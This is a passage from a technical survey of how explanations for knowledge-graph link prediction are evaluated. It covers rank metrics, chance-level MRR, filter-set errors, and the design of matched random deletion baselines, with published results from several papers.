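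Removing the unrelated test triples affects every explainer and baseline, so it mainly makes all of them look more damaging, whereas removing the deleted triples favours some choices over others. Betz and colleagues point out that one could do well on the test by searching the training data for a correct answer that scores higher than the target and giving that triple as the explanation. An explainer that isn't designed to exploit this, but favours triples with the same head and relation as the target, would also look somewhat more damaging than it is. Random triples from across the graph would rarely get this advantage, so a comparison with them would not reveal the error.

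The fix is to keep the original filter set throughout. A deleted triple is still true, and a model that ranks it highly without having been trained on it has made a correct inference. With the filter set fixed, the MRR stays at 1.0 until the model is retrained, so an experimenter can quickly check any implementation by computing the MRR before retraining. Wehner and colleagues adopted this fix and cite Betz and colleagues as their reason.

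### What MRR and Hits@k leave out

Correct ranks still have to be summarised, and the choice of summary can change which explainer wins. Lonardi and colleagues illustrate this with two targets that both start at rank 2, so the MRR is 0.5 and Hits@2, the share of targets ranked first or second, is 1. Three explainers each name some triples, and after deletion and retraining the targets have these ranks:

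| Explainer | New ranks | MRR | Mean rank change | Hits@1 | Hits@2 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 8 | 0.31 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

By MRR, A did the most damage, followed by B and then C. The mean rank change is also largest for A, but B and C tie because each lowered the targets by two places in total. By Hits@2, B is the best explainer because only B moved both targets. Hits@1 and Hits@10 did not change after the deletions, so they do not distinguish the three explainers.

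There is a good case for B, because faithfulness is a property of each explanation and A's explanation for the first target had no visible effect. A reader who wants to know how often an explainer is right should count the targets that moved. But retraining alone can cause a shift of one place, whereas a fall of six places is harder to dismiss.

When all targets start at rank 1, Hits@1 gives this count directly, and MRR adds a little information about how far the targets fell. An MRR of 0.5 could mean that every target fell to rank 2, or that half stayed first while the other half fell to the bottom of the list. Hits@1 would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it makes sense to report both metrics.

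The two metrics also constrain each other. A target that has lost first place is at rank 2 or lower and contributes at most 1/2 to the average, so

Hits@1 ≤ MRR ≤ (1 + Hits@1)/2

Readers can use this to check published tables. For TransE on Kinship, for example, Wehner and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 0.75 and an MRR of 0.89 for the no-removal control, but with that Hits@1 the MRR should not exceed 0.875. Averaging over runs does not change the limit, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. The software may have assigned fractional ranks to tied candidates, or one of the figures may be wrong.

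With 30 or 50 targets, researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing every rank. Lonardi and colleagues did so in bar charts. The charts show that many of the same targets kept their rank no matter which explainer chose the triples, which an average would not have shown.

### The MRR of a random ranking

An MRR of 0 is impossible, because even the last of N candidates contributes 1/N. To judge how much damage a low value represents, one needs to know what a model would score if it had no information about the target. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, treat this as a ranking in which the correct answer is equally likely to land at each position from 1 to N. The expected value of 1/rank is then

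(1/N) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) = H_N/N

where H_N is the Nth harmonic number, roughly ln N + 0.577. For FB15k-237, N is 14,505 and H_N is about 10.16, which gives 0.0007. By the same reasoning, the expected Hits@1 is 1/N and the expected rank is (N + 1)/2.

| Graph | Candidates | Chance MRR | Chance Hits@1 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,505 | 0.0007 | 0.00007 | 7,253 |
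| WN18RR | 40,943 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 | 20,472 |
| Kinship | 104 | 0.050 | 0.0096 | 52.5 |

Filtering raises these values slightly because it shortens the list of candidates. If a Kinship query has ten other known answers, N falls to 94 and the chance MRR rises to 0.055.

The chance level matters most on Kinship, where several explainers reached it. With DistMult, Wehner and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.04 after deleting the explanations from the AnyBURL Explainer or the HSIC-Lasso variant of KGEPrisma, and 0.05 for the K-Lasso variant. With TransE, the MRR was 0.05 for both Data Poisoning and Kelpie. Deleting these explanations removed everything that this test can detect. For 30 independent random ranks among 104 candidates, the standard deviation of the MRR is about 0.02, so a difference between 0.04 and 0.05 does not show which explainer is better.

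The same MRR can also mean very different things on different graphs. On Kinship, 0.05 is what a random ranking achieves. On FB15k-237, a model would score 0.05 if it placed every target at rank 20 out of 14,505, which requires a lot of information about the targets. Hoyt and colleagues propose an adjusted MRR to correct for this:

adjusted MRR = (MRR − H_N/N)/(1 − H_N/N)

The adjusted MRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one, whatever the size of the graph. A raw MRR of 0.05 becomes 0 on Kinship but stays at 0.05 on FB15k-237. In the experiments, the adjustment reversed one comparison. The embedding model TuckER had a higher raw MRR on Nations, a graph with 14 entities, than on WN18RR, but a lower adjusted MRR. On Nations, a random ranking gives an average raw MRR of 0.23.

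A model retrained without the evidence for a target may still score above chance, because it usually still learns what type of entity the relation takes as an answer. For example, a model with no information about Sawashiro could still rank countries above films and people as answers for her nationality. If it ranked 200 countries in random order and everything else below them, its expected MRR would be 0.03, about 40 times the chance level for FB15k-237.

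A model can also do worse than chance. The training scheme of Dettmers and colleagues assigns the label 0 to every tail that does not appear with a given head and relation in the training data. The target is not in the training data, so whenever its head and relation occur together there, the model is trained directly to treat the target as false. Published tables are too coarse to show such cases. On FB15k-237, an MRR of 0.00 to two decimals could come from a model that ranked every target just past 200 or from one that ranked them all last.

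## Random explanations drawn from the whole graph or from around the prediction

When the MRR falls after an experimenter deletes 100 triples that an explainer chose, it might have fallen as much if the experimenter had deleted any 100 triples, or any 100 triples about the same people and places. Deleting random triples from the whole graph tests the first possibility, and deleting random triples from around the prediction tests the second.

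### Two ways to draw a random explanation

Let G be the set of training triples, (h, r, t) the target prediction and k the number of triples to delete. A global random baseline draws k triples from G, all with the same probability. A local random baseline draws them from the target's neighbourhood, which in its simplest form is

N(h, t) = all triples in G that have h or t as their head or tail

For Miyuki Sawashiro's Japanese nationality, N contains every fact in the graph about her or Japan, including that Tokyo is in Japan. The rest of the removal test stays the same.

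The global baseline tests whether deleting any facts would have done the same damage. It might, because the new model has less training data or because targets chosen for their top rank tend to drop in rank after any retraining. If an explainer's triples do no more damage than global random ones, the test gives no reason to think that the explainer found anything.

The local baseline tests a more plausible alternative, that deleting any facts about these entities would have done the same damage. A model learns an entity's vector mainly from the triples that contain the entity. If Sawashiro appears in only four triples, deleting any one removes a quarter of the direct evidence about her, which might weaken the prediction of her nationality even if the deleted triple was about an award. An explainer that beats the global baseline but only ties with the local one has found the right part of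 the graph, though its choice within that part is no better than random.

Many explainers don't have to find the right part of the graph, because they search only near the prediction. Kelpie, for example, considers only triples that contain the target's head, and Sun, Shi and Tong (2025) observe in *eXpath* that most methods for explaining link prediction stay close to the head or tail. Such a method could beat the global baseline even if it chose among its candidates at random.

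On a large graph, the global baseline is also nearly the same as the no-removal control. Removing one triple for each of 100 targets deletes about 0.12% of the training triples in WN18RR and 0.04% of those in FB15k-237. If the predictions get much worse after such a small random deletion, the cause is probably retraining or the way the experimenter calculated the ranks. The global baseline is more informative when explanations are long and the graph is small. For example, removing 20 triples for each of 30 targets would delete about 6% of Kinship.

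### The first random controls

Both baselines come from research on data poisoning, which studies how someone could sabotage a model by altering its training data. Poisoning experiments follow the same steps as a removal test, so removal tests can use the same random controls. When Zhang and colleagues introduced Data Poisoning, there was no earlier method to compare it with, so they compared it with random choices.

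They used FB15k and WN18, the older versions of FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and deleted random triples in two ways. Direct deletions removed triples with the same head as the target, four per target on FB15k and one on WN18. Indirect deletions removed triples about a neighbour of the head, 20 per target on FB15k and five on WN18. For Sawashiro, a direct deletion might remove her birth in Tokyo, and an indirect one might remove another fact about Tokyo.

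The table shows the MRR for three embedding models, with the results of the direct form of Data Poisoning for comparison. TransR is a variant of TransE, and RESCAL is a forerunner of DistMult.

| Graph | Model | Before deletion | Random direct | Chosen direct | Random indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| FB15k | TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
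| FB15k | RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| WN18 | TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| WN18 | TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| WN18 | RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Random direct deletions changed the MRR by at most 0.03. The MRR rose in all six cases after random indirect deletions, by up to 0.05. Removing true facts about a neighbour is unlikely to help a model, so the rises probably reflect differences between training runs. On WN18, the chosen triples lowered the MRR by 0.25 to 0.38 more than the random ones did, far more than such differences could explain. On FB15k, the gap was only 0.06 or 0.07, but the chosen triples lowered the MRR more for all three models.

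The random deletions look harmless here partly because Zhang and colleagues chose 100 random test triples as targets regardless of rank, so the MRR started well below 1. A target at rank 30 can move up or down after retraining, whereas a target at rank 1 can only stay or fall. The same random deletions would therefore probably look more damaging in an experiment that uses only top-ranked targets.

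Both kinds of deletion also stayed near the target's head. The experiment therefore had two local baselines of different widths and no global one.

### Separating local from global

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) ran both baselines in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*. Random_n deletes one triple per target from the neighbourhood N(h, t), and Random_g deletes one per target from anywhere in the training graph. For each model, they sampled 100 targets from the test triples that the model ranked first. TransE ranked only 15 of the WN18RR test triples first, so its results on that graph come from 15 targets.

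All MRR and Hits@1 values start at 1. After the random deletions and retraining they were:

| Graph | Model | MRR, local | MRR, global | Hits@1, local | Hits@1, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
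| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On WN18RR, local deletion lowered the MRR by 0.10 to 0.17 more than global deletion did. On FB15k-237 the gap was between 0 and 0.04, so it made almost no difference where the random triple came from.

On FB15k-237, global deletion lowered the MRR by 0.25 to 0.37, although it removed only 0.04% of the training data. The lost triples can hardly have caused this drop. Two likely causes are retraining and the filter set error that Betz and colleagues found in this protocol. The error lowers the MRR even without retraining, and it does so more where queries have many correct answers, which is more likely in a dense graph such as FB15k-237 than in WN18RR.

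Bhardwaj and colleagues did not run a control with nothing removed, so their results cannot separate these causes. Both causes affect the local and global baselines similarly, so the gap between the baselines is more reliable than either value alone. Even the gap may be slightly too large, because a local draw is more likely than a global one to remove a correct answer to the target's query from the filter set.

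A measure that compares the retrained model only with the original hides this problem. Sun and colleagues define the effect of a deletion as

δMRR = 1 − (MRR after deletion)/(MRR before deletion)

For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the most damaging method that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested has a δMRR of 0.44, while the same figure calculated for global random deletion is 0.35. Deleting a random triple from anywhere in the graph would therefore have produced about four fifths of the effect.

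### Explainers that beat only the global baseline

On WN18RR, Gradient Rollback looks useful only when compared with the global baseline. It records how each training triple shifts the model's vectors during training, and estimates the triple's influence from the sum of these shifts. Deleting the triples it chose left an MRR of 0.95 for DistMult, 0.93 for ComplEx, 0.95 for ConvE and 0.84 for TransE. On all four models, this did slightly more damage than global random deletion but less than local random deletion.

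Earlier papers had defined the neighbourhood in different ways, so Bhardwaj and colleagues made every method choose from the same N(h, t), which makes the comparison fair to Gradient Rollback in one important respect. A triple picked at random from Gradient Rollback's own candidates therefore did more damage than the one it selected. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the method fails because its estimate ignores the target.

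Data Poisoning had mixed results. With DistMult, its choices left an MRR of 0.88 on WN18RR, clearly below the global baseline's 0.97 but no better than the local baseline's 0.87. The pattern was the same with ComplEx. With ConvE and TransE, its choices left MRRs of 0.71 and 0.54, comfortably beating both baselines. Data Poisoning would have seemed successful on all four models if it had been compared only with the global baseline.

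A simple method can beat the local baseline. It multiplies the three vectors of each triple coordinate by coordinate, as DistMult does before summing the products, and picks the neighbouring triple whose resulting vector is closest in direction to the target's. Deleting the triples it picked lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.25.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to degrade the models' predictions by adding false triples, and the choice of baseline mattered there too. For TransE on WN18RR, adding a random triple in the neighbourhood lowered the MRR to 0.76, while adding one elsewhere lowered it only to 0.93. The methods that chose triples deliberately reached values between 0.77 and 0.95. Most beat the global baseline, but none beat the local one. These numbers are rough because there were only 15 targets, but a reader who saw only the global baseline would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

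### The chance of hitting a decisive triple

The chance that a random draw includes a triple that matters to the prediction explains much of the difference between the two graphs. To calculate this chance, suppose that a prediction depends on exactly one training triple, called the decisive triple, which contains the target's head or tail.

Each triple links two entities, so an entity appears on average in 2 × triples/entities triples. An experimenter can delete only training triples, and for these *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo and Difallah, 2025) reports averages of 4.28 for WN18RR and 37.52 for FB15k-237. Including the validation and test triples raises the averages to about 4.5 and 43.

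A target has two entities, so its neighbourhood contains about 9 triples on WN18RR and 75 on FB15k-237, ignoring the few triples that contain both entities. One local draw therefore picks the decisive triple about 1 time in 9 on WN18RR and 1 in 75 on FB15k-237 (1 in 85 using the full dataset sizes). One global draw picks it 1 time in 86,835 on WN18RR and 1 in 272,115 on FB15k-237.

Deleting the random triples for all targets together barely helps the global baseline. With 100 targets on WN18RR, each decisive triple has a 100 in 86,835 chance of being deleted. In about nine runs out of ten, none of the 100 targets would lose its decisive triple.

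These figures give a rough prediction for the experiment of Bhardwaj and colleagues. If every hit sends a target to the bottom of the list and every miss leaves it in place, local deletion should lower the MRR by about 0.12 more than global deletion on WN18RR, and about 0.01 more on FB15k-237. The measured gaps were 0.10 to 0.17 on WN18RR and 0 to 0.04 on FB15k-237. This is surprisingly good agreement for such a crude calculation, and some of it may be luck.

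The assumption of a single decisive triple is plausible for WN18RR. When Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted the most similar neighbouring triple, 84% of DistMult's targets lost first place. On FB15k-237, 61% of targets lost first place with the same method, compared with 47% after global random deletion. So either most predictions on this denser graph had no decisive triple, or the method failed to find it.

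Redundant evidence makes hits much rarer. Suppose that two triples each suffice for the prediction, so that only deleting both does any damage. A baseline that draws k triples from a neighbourhood of n hits both with probability

k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1))

The probability is 0 with one triple per target. With four, it is 1 in 6 if the neighbourhood has 9 triples and about 1 in 460 if it has 75.

On dense graphs, the local baseline does little more damage than the global one, so an explainer can beat it while being wrong most of the time. For example, an explainer that finds the decisive triple for one target in ten and picks irrelevant triples for the rest would roughly tie with local random deletion on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, it would find the decisive triple about seven times as often as local random deletion.

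### Different meanings of "local"

The chance of a hit also depends on which triples count as local. The next table gives the average chance for a single draw, calculated from the training triples. The calculation assumes that the decisive triple is among those the experimenter can draw.

| Triples in the draw | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| those with the target's head as their head | 1 in 2 | 1 in 19 |
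| those that contain the target's head | 1 in 4 | 1 in 38 |
| those that contain the target's head or tail | 1 in 9 | 1 in 75 |
| all training triples | 1 in 86,835 | 1 in 272,115 |

Zhang and colleagues used the definition in the top row for their direct deletions, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used the one in the third row. The definition in the second row matches the triples that Kelpie considers.

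A narrow definition makes a random draw more likely to hit the decisive triple, but only if the definition includes that triple. If the model relies on Tokyo's location to predict Sawashiro's nationality, a draw limited to triples about her can't remove that fact. The narrowest definition also excludes any reversed copy of the target, because the target's head is the tail of that copy. This gap is serious on WN18RR, where many targets have reversed copies in the training data.

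Wehner and colleagues draw random paths instead of separate triples. Their global baseline takes a path from anywhere in the training graph, and their local baseline takes one that starts or ends at the target's head or tail. The paths have two triples on FB15k-237, three on WN18RR and one on Kinship, to match the clauses KGEPrisma uses. They expect the local baseline to be stronger because triples near the target should affect it more.

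If the decisive triple contains one of the target's entities, a local path is less likely to include it than the path's length suggests, because only the triple at one end of the path has to contain such an entity. On WN18RR, a path of three triples has roughly a 1 in 9 chance of including the decisive triple, about the same as a single local draw. Three separate draws from the neighbourhood would have a chance of about 1 in 3.

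Random paths can include triples further from the prediction than those in N(h, t). In the chain that links Paris to Europe through Île-de-France and France, the middle triple contains neither Paris nor Europe, so a random path can remove it but a draw from N(h, t) cannot. This advantage is limited, because removing the first or last triple also breaks the chain, and both are in N(h, t).

### Entities with very many triples

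The average entity has a smaller neighbourhood than the entities in a typical target, because some entities have far more triples than others. An entity with 1,000 triples will appear in roughly 100 times as many targets as an entity with 10, so targets tend to contain well-connected entities.

Baltatzis and Costabello (2023) report figures in *KGEx* that show the size of this effect. KGEx is an explainer that trains small surrogate models on parts of the graph around a target. Baltatzis and Costabello took 100 FB15k-237 targets that the original models ranked first, collected each target's neighbourhood, and added the triples from a ten-step random walk. The resulting subgraphs averaged 521 triples. The walk can add at most ten, so the neighbourhoods alone must have averaged at least 511, about seven times the 75 calculated above.

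It does not follow that a local draw hits the decisive triple only 1 time in 511. Suppose that half the targets have neighbourhoods of 22 triples and the other half have neighbourhoods of 1,000. The average size is 511, but the average chance of a hit is

(1/22 + 1/1,000)/2 ≈ 0.023

or about 1 in 43. Nearly all the hits come from the small neighbourhoods. An experimenter who wants the correct figure has to calculate 1/n for each target and average the results. The spread is wide enough on FB15k-237 that Bhardwaj and colleagues report the median number of neighbours instead of the mean.

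The sampling procedure also matters when neighbourhoods differ in size. Suppose that Sawashiro appears in 10 training triples and Japan in 1,000. If the experimenter draws uniformly from the combined neighbourhood, about 99% of the draws will be facts about Japan, and the chance of drawing Sawashiro's birthplace is about 1 in 1,000. If the experimenter first tosses a coin to choose between the two entities and then draws one of the chosen entity's triples, the chance is 1 in 20. Both procedures fit the description "a random triple from the target's neighbourhood", but the second is about 50 times as likely to remove the birthplace.

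The difference also affects how much damage a deletion does. Deleting one of Japan's 1,000 triples will barely move Japan's vector, whereas deleting one of Sawashiro's 10 might move hers noticeably. A baseline that draws uniformly from the combined neighbourhood will mostly delete triples that have little effect, so an explainer that selects only from the head's triples could beat it without choosing well among them.

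Random paths have a similar problem even when they come from the whole graph. If we ignore the direction of the arrows, an entity with 10 triples is the midpoint of 45 two-step paths, while one with 1,000 is the midpoint of 499,500. Drawing uniformly from all such paths will therefore mostly delete triples around the best-connected entities. Picking a random triple and extending it by one step will do so less often. To make a baseline reproducible, a paper has to state both where the triples came from and how they were drawn.

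### Uneven reporting

Choosing random triples takes almost no time. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed 0.024 seconds to pick the local random triples for DistMult on WN18RR, compared with more than 4,700 seconds for influence functions, the slowest method in their comparison. Most of the compute goes into retraining the model for each baseline, which takes as much as testing one more explainer.

Even so, recent papers do not always include either baseline. Wehner and colleagues report both, along with the no-removal control. Kubo and Difallah compare RAW-Explainer, which explains graph neural networks, with four other explainers but not with a random explanation. They delete random triples from the graph, but only to check how well the network that scores the explanations works when data is missing.

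Their main test measures sufficiency. They fine-tune the original network on explanations for validation queries, then measure how well it answers test queries from their explanations alone. With up to 25 triples per explanation on WN18RR, the five explainers had MRRs between 0.445 and 0.482. A suitable local baseline would be a random connected set of 25 triples around the entity in each query. If that baseline had an MRR of 0.44, the explainers would have added very little, and if it had an MRR of 0.20, they would have added a great deal. The published comparison doesn't show which is the case because it ranks the explainers only against one another.

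Baltatzis and Costabello likewise have no random deletion baseline. They judge KGEx by how well its surrogate models rank the targets that the original model ranked first, so their experiment does not test whether deleting the triples KGEx selects would harm the prediction more than deleting other nearby triples.

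## What a random baseline must hold equal

In a fair comparison, an explainer and a random baseline differ only in which triples they choose. An explanation can also differ from a random draw in how many triples it has, where they come from, how they connect, and how much of an entity's data they remove. Any of these differences can affect how much deleting the triples damages the prediction, whether or not the prediction relied on them. A matched baseline is a random draw that shares some of these properties with the explanation. The match can be loose, copying only the number of triples, or strict, copying even their relations.

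### Targets, filter set and training settings

However strict the matching is, the explainer and the baseline must be tested on the same targets. Suppose that fragile targets drop out of first place after any deletion and all others stay there. If 21 of the explainer's 30 targets are fragile but only 9 of the baseline's 30 are, Hits@1 will be 0.3 for the explainer and 0.7 for the baseline, even if both delete random triples. The targets can differ by accident when an explainer returns nothing for some of them and the experimenter leaves those out of the explainer's average. Keeping them in and deleting nothing for them avoids this. Every method must also use the original filter set.

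The hyperparameters, such as the length of the vectors and the learning rate, affect both the model and the choice of targets. Lonardi and colleagues first trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 with the settings from Kelpie's code repository. The model's loss on the validation data rose during training, so they chose new settings. Hits@1 on the test data was 0.271 with the old settings and 0.227 with the new ones, so the two models have different sets of top-ranked triples that can serve as targets. This may be one reason Kelpie's explanations did less damage in this experiment than in the original by Rossi and colleagues.

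For the same reason, researchers cannot reuse a baseline from another paper. When Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted one random local triple per target, ComplEx had an MRR of 0.65 on FB15k-237. When Lonardi and colleagues deleted nearly four triples per target that Kelpie had chosen, it had an MRR of 0.82. These figures are not comparable because the two experiments used different targets, filter sets and settings. Comparing them would lead to the absurd conclusion that one random triple does twice as much damage as a whole Kelpie explanation.

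Training involves chance even when the hyperparameters are fixed. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) lists four things that vary with the random seed: the corrupted triples, the order of the training triples, the starting vectors and the dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. An experimenter should let these vary in the same way for the explainer and the baseline.

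### The number of triples

Suppose an entity has twelve training facts and a prediction depends on only one of them. Deleting that fact sends the target to the bottom of the list, and deleting any other has no effect. An explainer picks ten of the twelve facts at random to delete, while the baseline deletes one at random. The explainer deletes the decisive fact 10 times in 12 and the baseline 1 time in 12. Over many such targets, the MRR would be about 0.17 for the explainer and 0.92 for the baseline.

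The explainer knows nothing about the model, yet it wins by 0.75. The mismatch also matters if the evidence is redundant. If two of the twelve facts each suffice for the prediction, a single deletion never does any damage, while ten random deletions remove both facts with probability (10 × 9)/(12 × 11) ≈ 0.68:

| Deletion | MRR with one decisive triple | MRR with two triples that each suffice |
|---|---|---|
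| 1 random fact | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 random facts | 0.17 | 0.32 |

To match explanation size, a random baseline must draw as many triples for each target as that target's explanation contains. Matching the average size is not enough, because an explainer might return ten triples for some targets and one for others.

When an explanation contains ten of twelve triples, however, even a matched baseline is a weak test. Any two sets of ten share at least eight triples, and a random draw would include the decisive one 83% of the time, so a perfect explainer could beat it by only 0.17. With explanations of three triples, the random draw would include the decisive one 25% of the time, and a perfect explainer could beat it by 0.75. It therefore helps to limit every explainer to a few triples, or to test several explanation lengths.

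Published results show how strongly length can affect a comparison. Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, introduced Power-Link, which explains the predictions of graph neural networks by paths from the head to the tail. Such a network computes its vectors from the edges of the graph each time it runs, so an experimenter can delete edges and run it again without retraining. The table gives the share of 500 targets from FB15k-237 that dropped in rank after the removal of one, three or five paths, for one of the nine models in the experiment:

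| Explainer | 1 path | 3 paths | 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Link | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.836 |
| PaGE-Link | 0.588 | 0.746 | 0.832 |
| PGExplainer | 0.588 | 0.746 | 0.830 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.558 | 0.696 | 0.772 |

Power-Link scores best in every column. But GNNExplainer, the weakest of the four explainers, easily beats it if GNNExplainer removes three paths and Power-Link removes only one. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the explainers at equal numbers of paths. However, paths differ in length, so explainers that remove the same number of paths can remove different numbers of triples.

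The way an explainer counts triples can hide the mismatch. In *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs via Levelwise Filtering*, Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi extended Kelpie by grouping similar facts into "quotient triples". In their example, one quotient triple stands for four facts, each linking Keanu Reeves to a different cyberpunk film he acted in. The removal test deletes all the facts behind each quotient triple. To explain a model's prediction that the actress Gabourey Sidibe is American, the coarsest version of the method returned two quotient triples that stood for seven facts, while plain Kelpie returned three facts.

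With ConvE on DB100K, an extract from DBpedia, this version lowered Hits@1 by 0.84 and plain Kelpie by 0.60. The published results do not include the number of facts deleted, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from choosing better facts and how much from deleting more of them. Larger deletions did not always lower Hits@1 more. With ComplEx on YAGO4-20, the setting of the Sidibe example, plain Kelpie lowered it by 0.65 and the coarsest version by 0.62.

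A random baseline can have the same problem as a rival explainer. In the KGEPrisma experiment, for instance, Wehner and colleagues fixed the length of the random path but deleted every triple in an explanation.

### Kelpie with four triples and with one

Lonardi and colleagues tested explanations of 50 ComplEx predictions on FB15k-237 in five settings. One setting limited Kelpie to a single triple, so the experiment includes Kelpie explanations of two lengths. The numbers of places and targets in the table are calculated from the published averages.

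| Setting | Mean number of triples | Mean rank change | Places lost in total | Targets that lost first place | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 29 | 14 | 0.821 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 15 | 10 | 0.890 |
| Kelpie, one triple | 1 | 0.28 | 14 | 11 | 0.882 |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 8 | 7 | 0.927 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 7 | 2 | 0.973 |

Kelpie seems almost twice as effective as Data Poisoning only when it is allowed to delete nearly four times as many triples. When each method deletes one triple, the two are practically equal. The difference between 0.28 and 0.30 amounts to one target falling one more place, and Kelpie displaced one more target than Data Poisoning.

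Kelpie stops at four triples, so a mean length of 3.92 implies that at least 46 of the 50 explanations reached that limit.

Lonardi and colleagues argue that most studies compare explainers by effectiveness and ignore explanation length. They use a Pareto comparison, which counts both, so a more effective explanation is not better if it is also longer. Under this comparison, neither Kelpie nor Data Poisoning beats the other, because Kelpie is more effective and Data Poisoning needs fewer triples. Data Poisoning beats the three remaining settings, whose explanations are the same length as its own but produce a smaller mean rank change.

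The rule makes sense because readers find short explanations easier to understand, but its results can be fragile. Data Poisoning beats the one-triple version of Kelpie by a single place, and measuring effectiveness by MRR or Hits@1 reverses the order. The rule also leaves open the main question of whether the additional triples in a longer, more damaging explanation were well chosen, because it counts such an explanation as a draw either way.

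A random baseline of the same length could settle that question. For an explanation of k triples, one would calculate

excess damage = damage from the explanation − average damage from k random triples

Suppose one random triple about the head caused a mean rank change of 0.05 and four caused 0.40. Kelpie's excess would be 0.23 with one triple and 0.18 with four, so the longer explanations would be worse than the short ones after accounting for size. If four random triples instead caused only 0.10, the excess of the longer explanations would be 0.48, and Kelpie's additional triples would have been good choices. Lonardi and colleagues ran neither a random baseline nor a no-removal control, so their results fit both possibilities.

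### The pool of candidates

Two explainers that give explanations of the same length can still differ in which triples they may choose from. If the target's tail is the USA, CRIAGE must pick one of the hundreds or thousands of facts with that tail, most of which have little influence on any one person's nationality. Its weak result in the experiment above may therefore reflect the triples available to it more than how it chooses among them. A baseline that draws random triples about the head would be unfairly strong for CRIAGE, and one that draws from the whole graph is too weak to be a fair test of Kelpie.

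A matched random baseline applies the explainer's own restrictions and then draws at random from the remaining facts. For Kelpie, it would draw from the 10, 20 or 30 facts about the head entity that Kelpie's distance-based filter keeps. A second baseline could draw from all facts about the head entity. If removing facts drawn with the filter damages predictions much more than removing facts drawn without it, the filter accounts for part of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to Kelpie's search.

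Barile and colleagues tested a change of this kind. Kelpie's filter ranks "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Obama signed Obamacare" equally, because Honolulu and Obamacare are each one step from the United States in their example graph. Their filter also counts the classes two entities share, so it ranks the Honolulu fact higher. The search that follows is unchanged. With ConvE on DB100K, Hits@1 fell by 0.91 with the new filter and by 0.60 with Kelpie's. In the other eight combinations of model and graph, the difference was at most 0.06 in either direction. One large difference out of nine could be due to chance variation in training, but it shows that the pool should have its own baseline.

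### The shape of the explanation

Some explainers return separate facts, some return paths and others return connected subgraphs. Removing a path that links the head to the tail can do more damage than removing the same number of scattered facts, because the inference from head to tail may depend on that path. An explainer that returned any path from head to tail, without using any information about the model, would therefore probably beat a random path that starts at the head and leads somewhere else.

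A fair baseline for a path explanation is a random path of the same length between the same two entities. For a connected subgraph, the baseline can start with a random triple from the pool and add random neighbouring triples until it is the same size as the explanation.

Chang and colleagues compared explanations of the same shape. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score each edge and normally return a loose set of edges, so they ran a shortest-path search on the scores to obtain paths. Running the same search on random edge scores would give a baseline that has the same form as the explanations but contains no information about the model. They compared only the four explainers, so their results don't show how much damage an arbitrary path between head and tail would do.

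### The share of an entity's facts

Removing an explanation can delete a much larger share of one entity's facts than removing random triples does, even when both sets have the same size and come from the same neighbourhood. If Sawashiro has 10 training triples and Japan has 1,000, removing an explanation made of four facts about Sawashiro deletes 40% of her triples, while removing four random triples from the combined neighbourhood deletes 0.4% of them on average. Removing the explanation therefore disturbs her vector far more, whichever four of her facts it contains.

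To remove this mismatch, the sampler should take the same number of triples from each entity in the target triple. If an explanation contains three facts about Sawashiro and one about Japan, the random draw should too. Paths also contain triples that include neither entity, and the sampler can replace those with triples whose entities have a similar degree (the number of triples an entity appears in), for example within a factor of two.

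### Entities left without any facts

In the extreme case, an explanation includes every training triple about an entity, and all of them are deleted. The entity's vector then starts at random values, and although corrupted triples may still change it, they carry no information about what is true of the entity. Predictions about the entity will usually fail, whichever deleted facts mattered, and even if no single one did.

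On a sparse graph, an explainer may delete every training triple about an entity. DB50K, a smaller extract from DBpedia, has 32,194 training triples and 24,620 entities, an average of 2.6 triples per entity. Barile and colleagues report that 91 of their 100 TransE targets on this graph had fewer than five training triples about the head, so an explainer that returns up to four triples could delete all of them. Kelpie lowered Hits@1 by 0.93 on these targets, but the published results do not show how many entities lost all their triples. The drop could therefore come from choosing the right triples or from deleting everything about the head. With ConvE, Kelpie lowered Hits@1 by only 0.42 on the same graph, although its targets were different.

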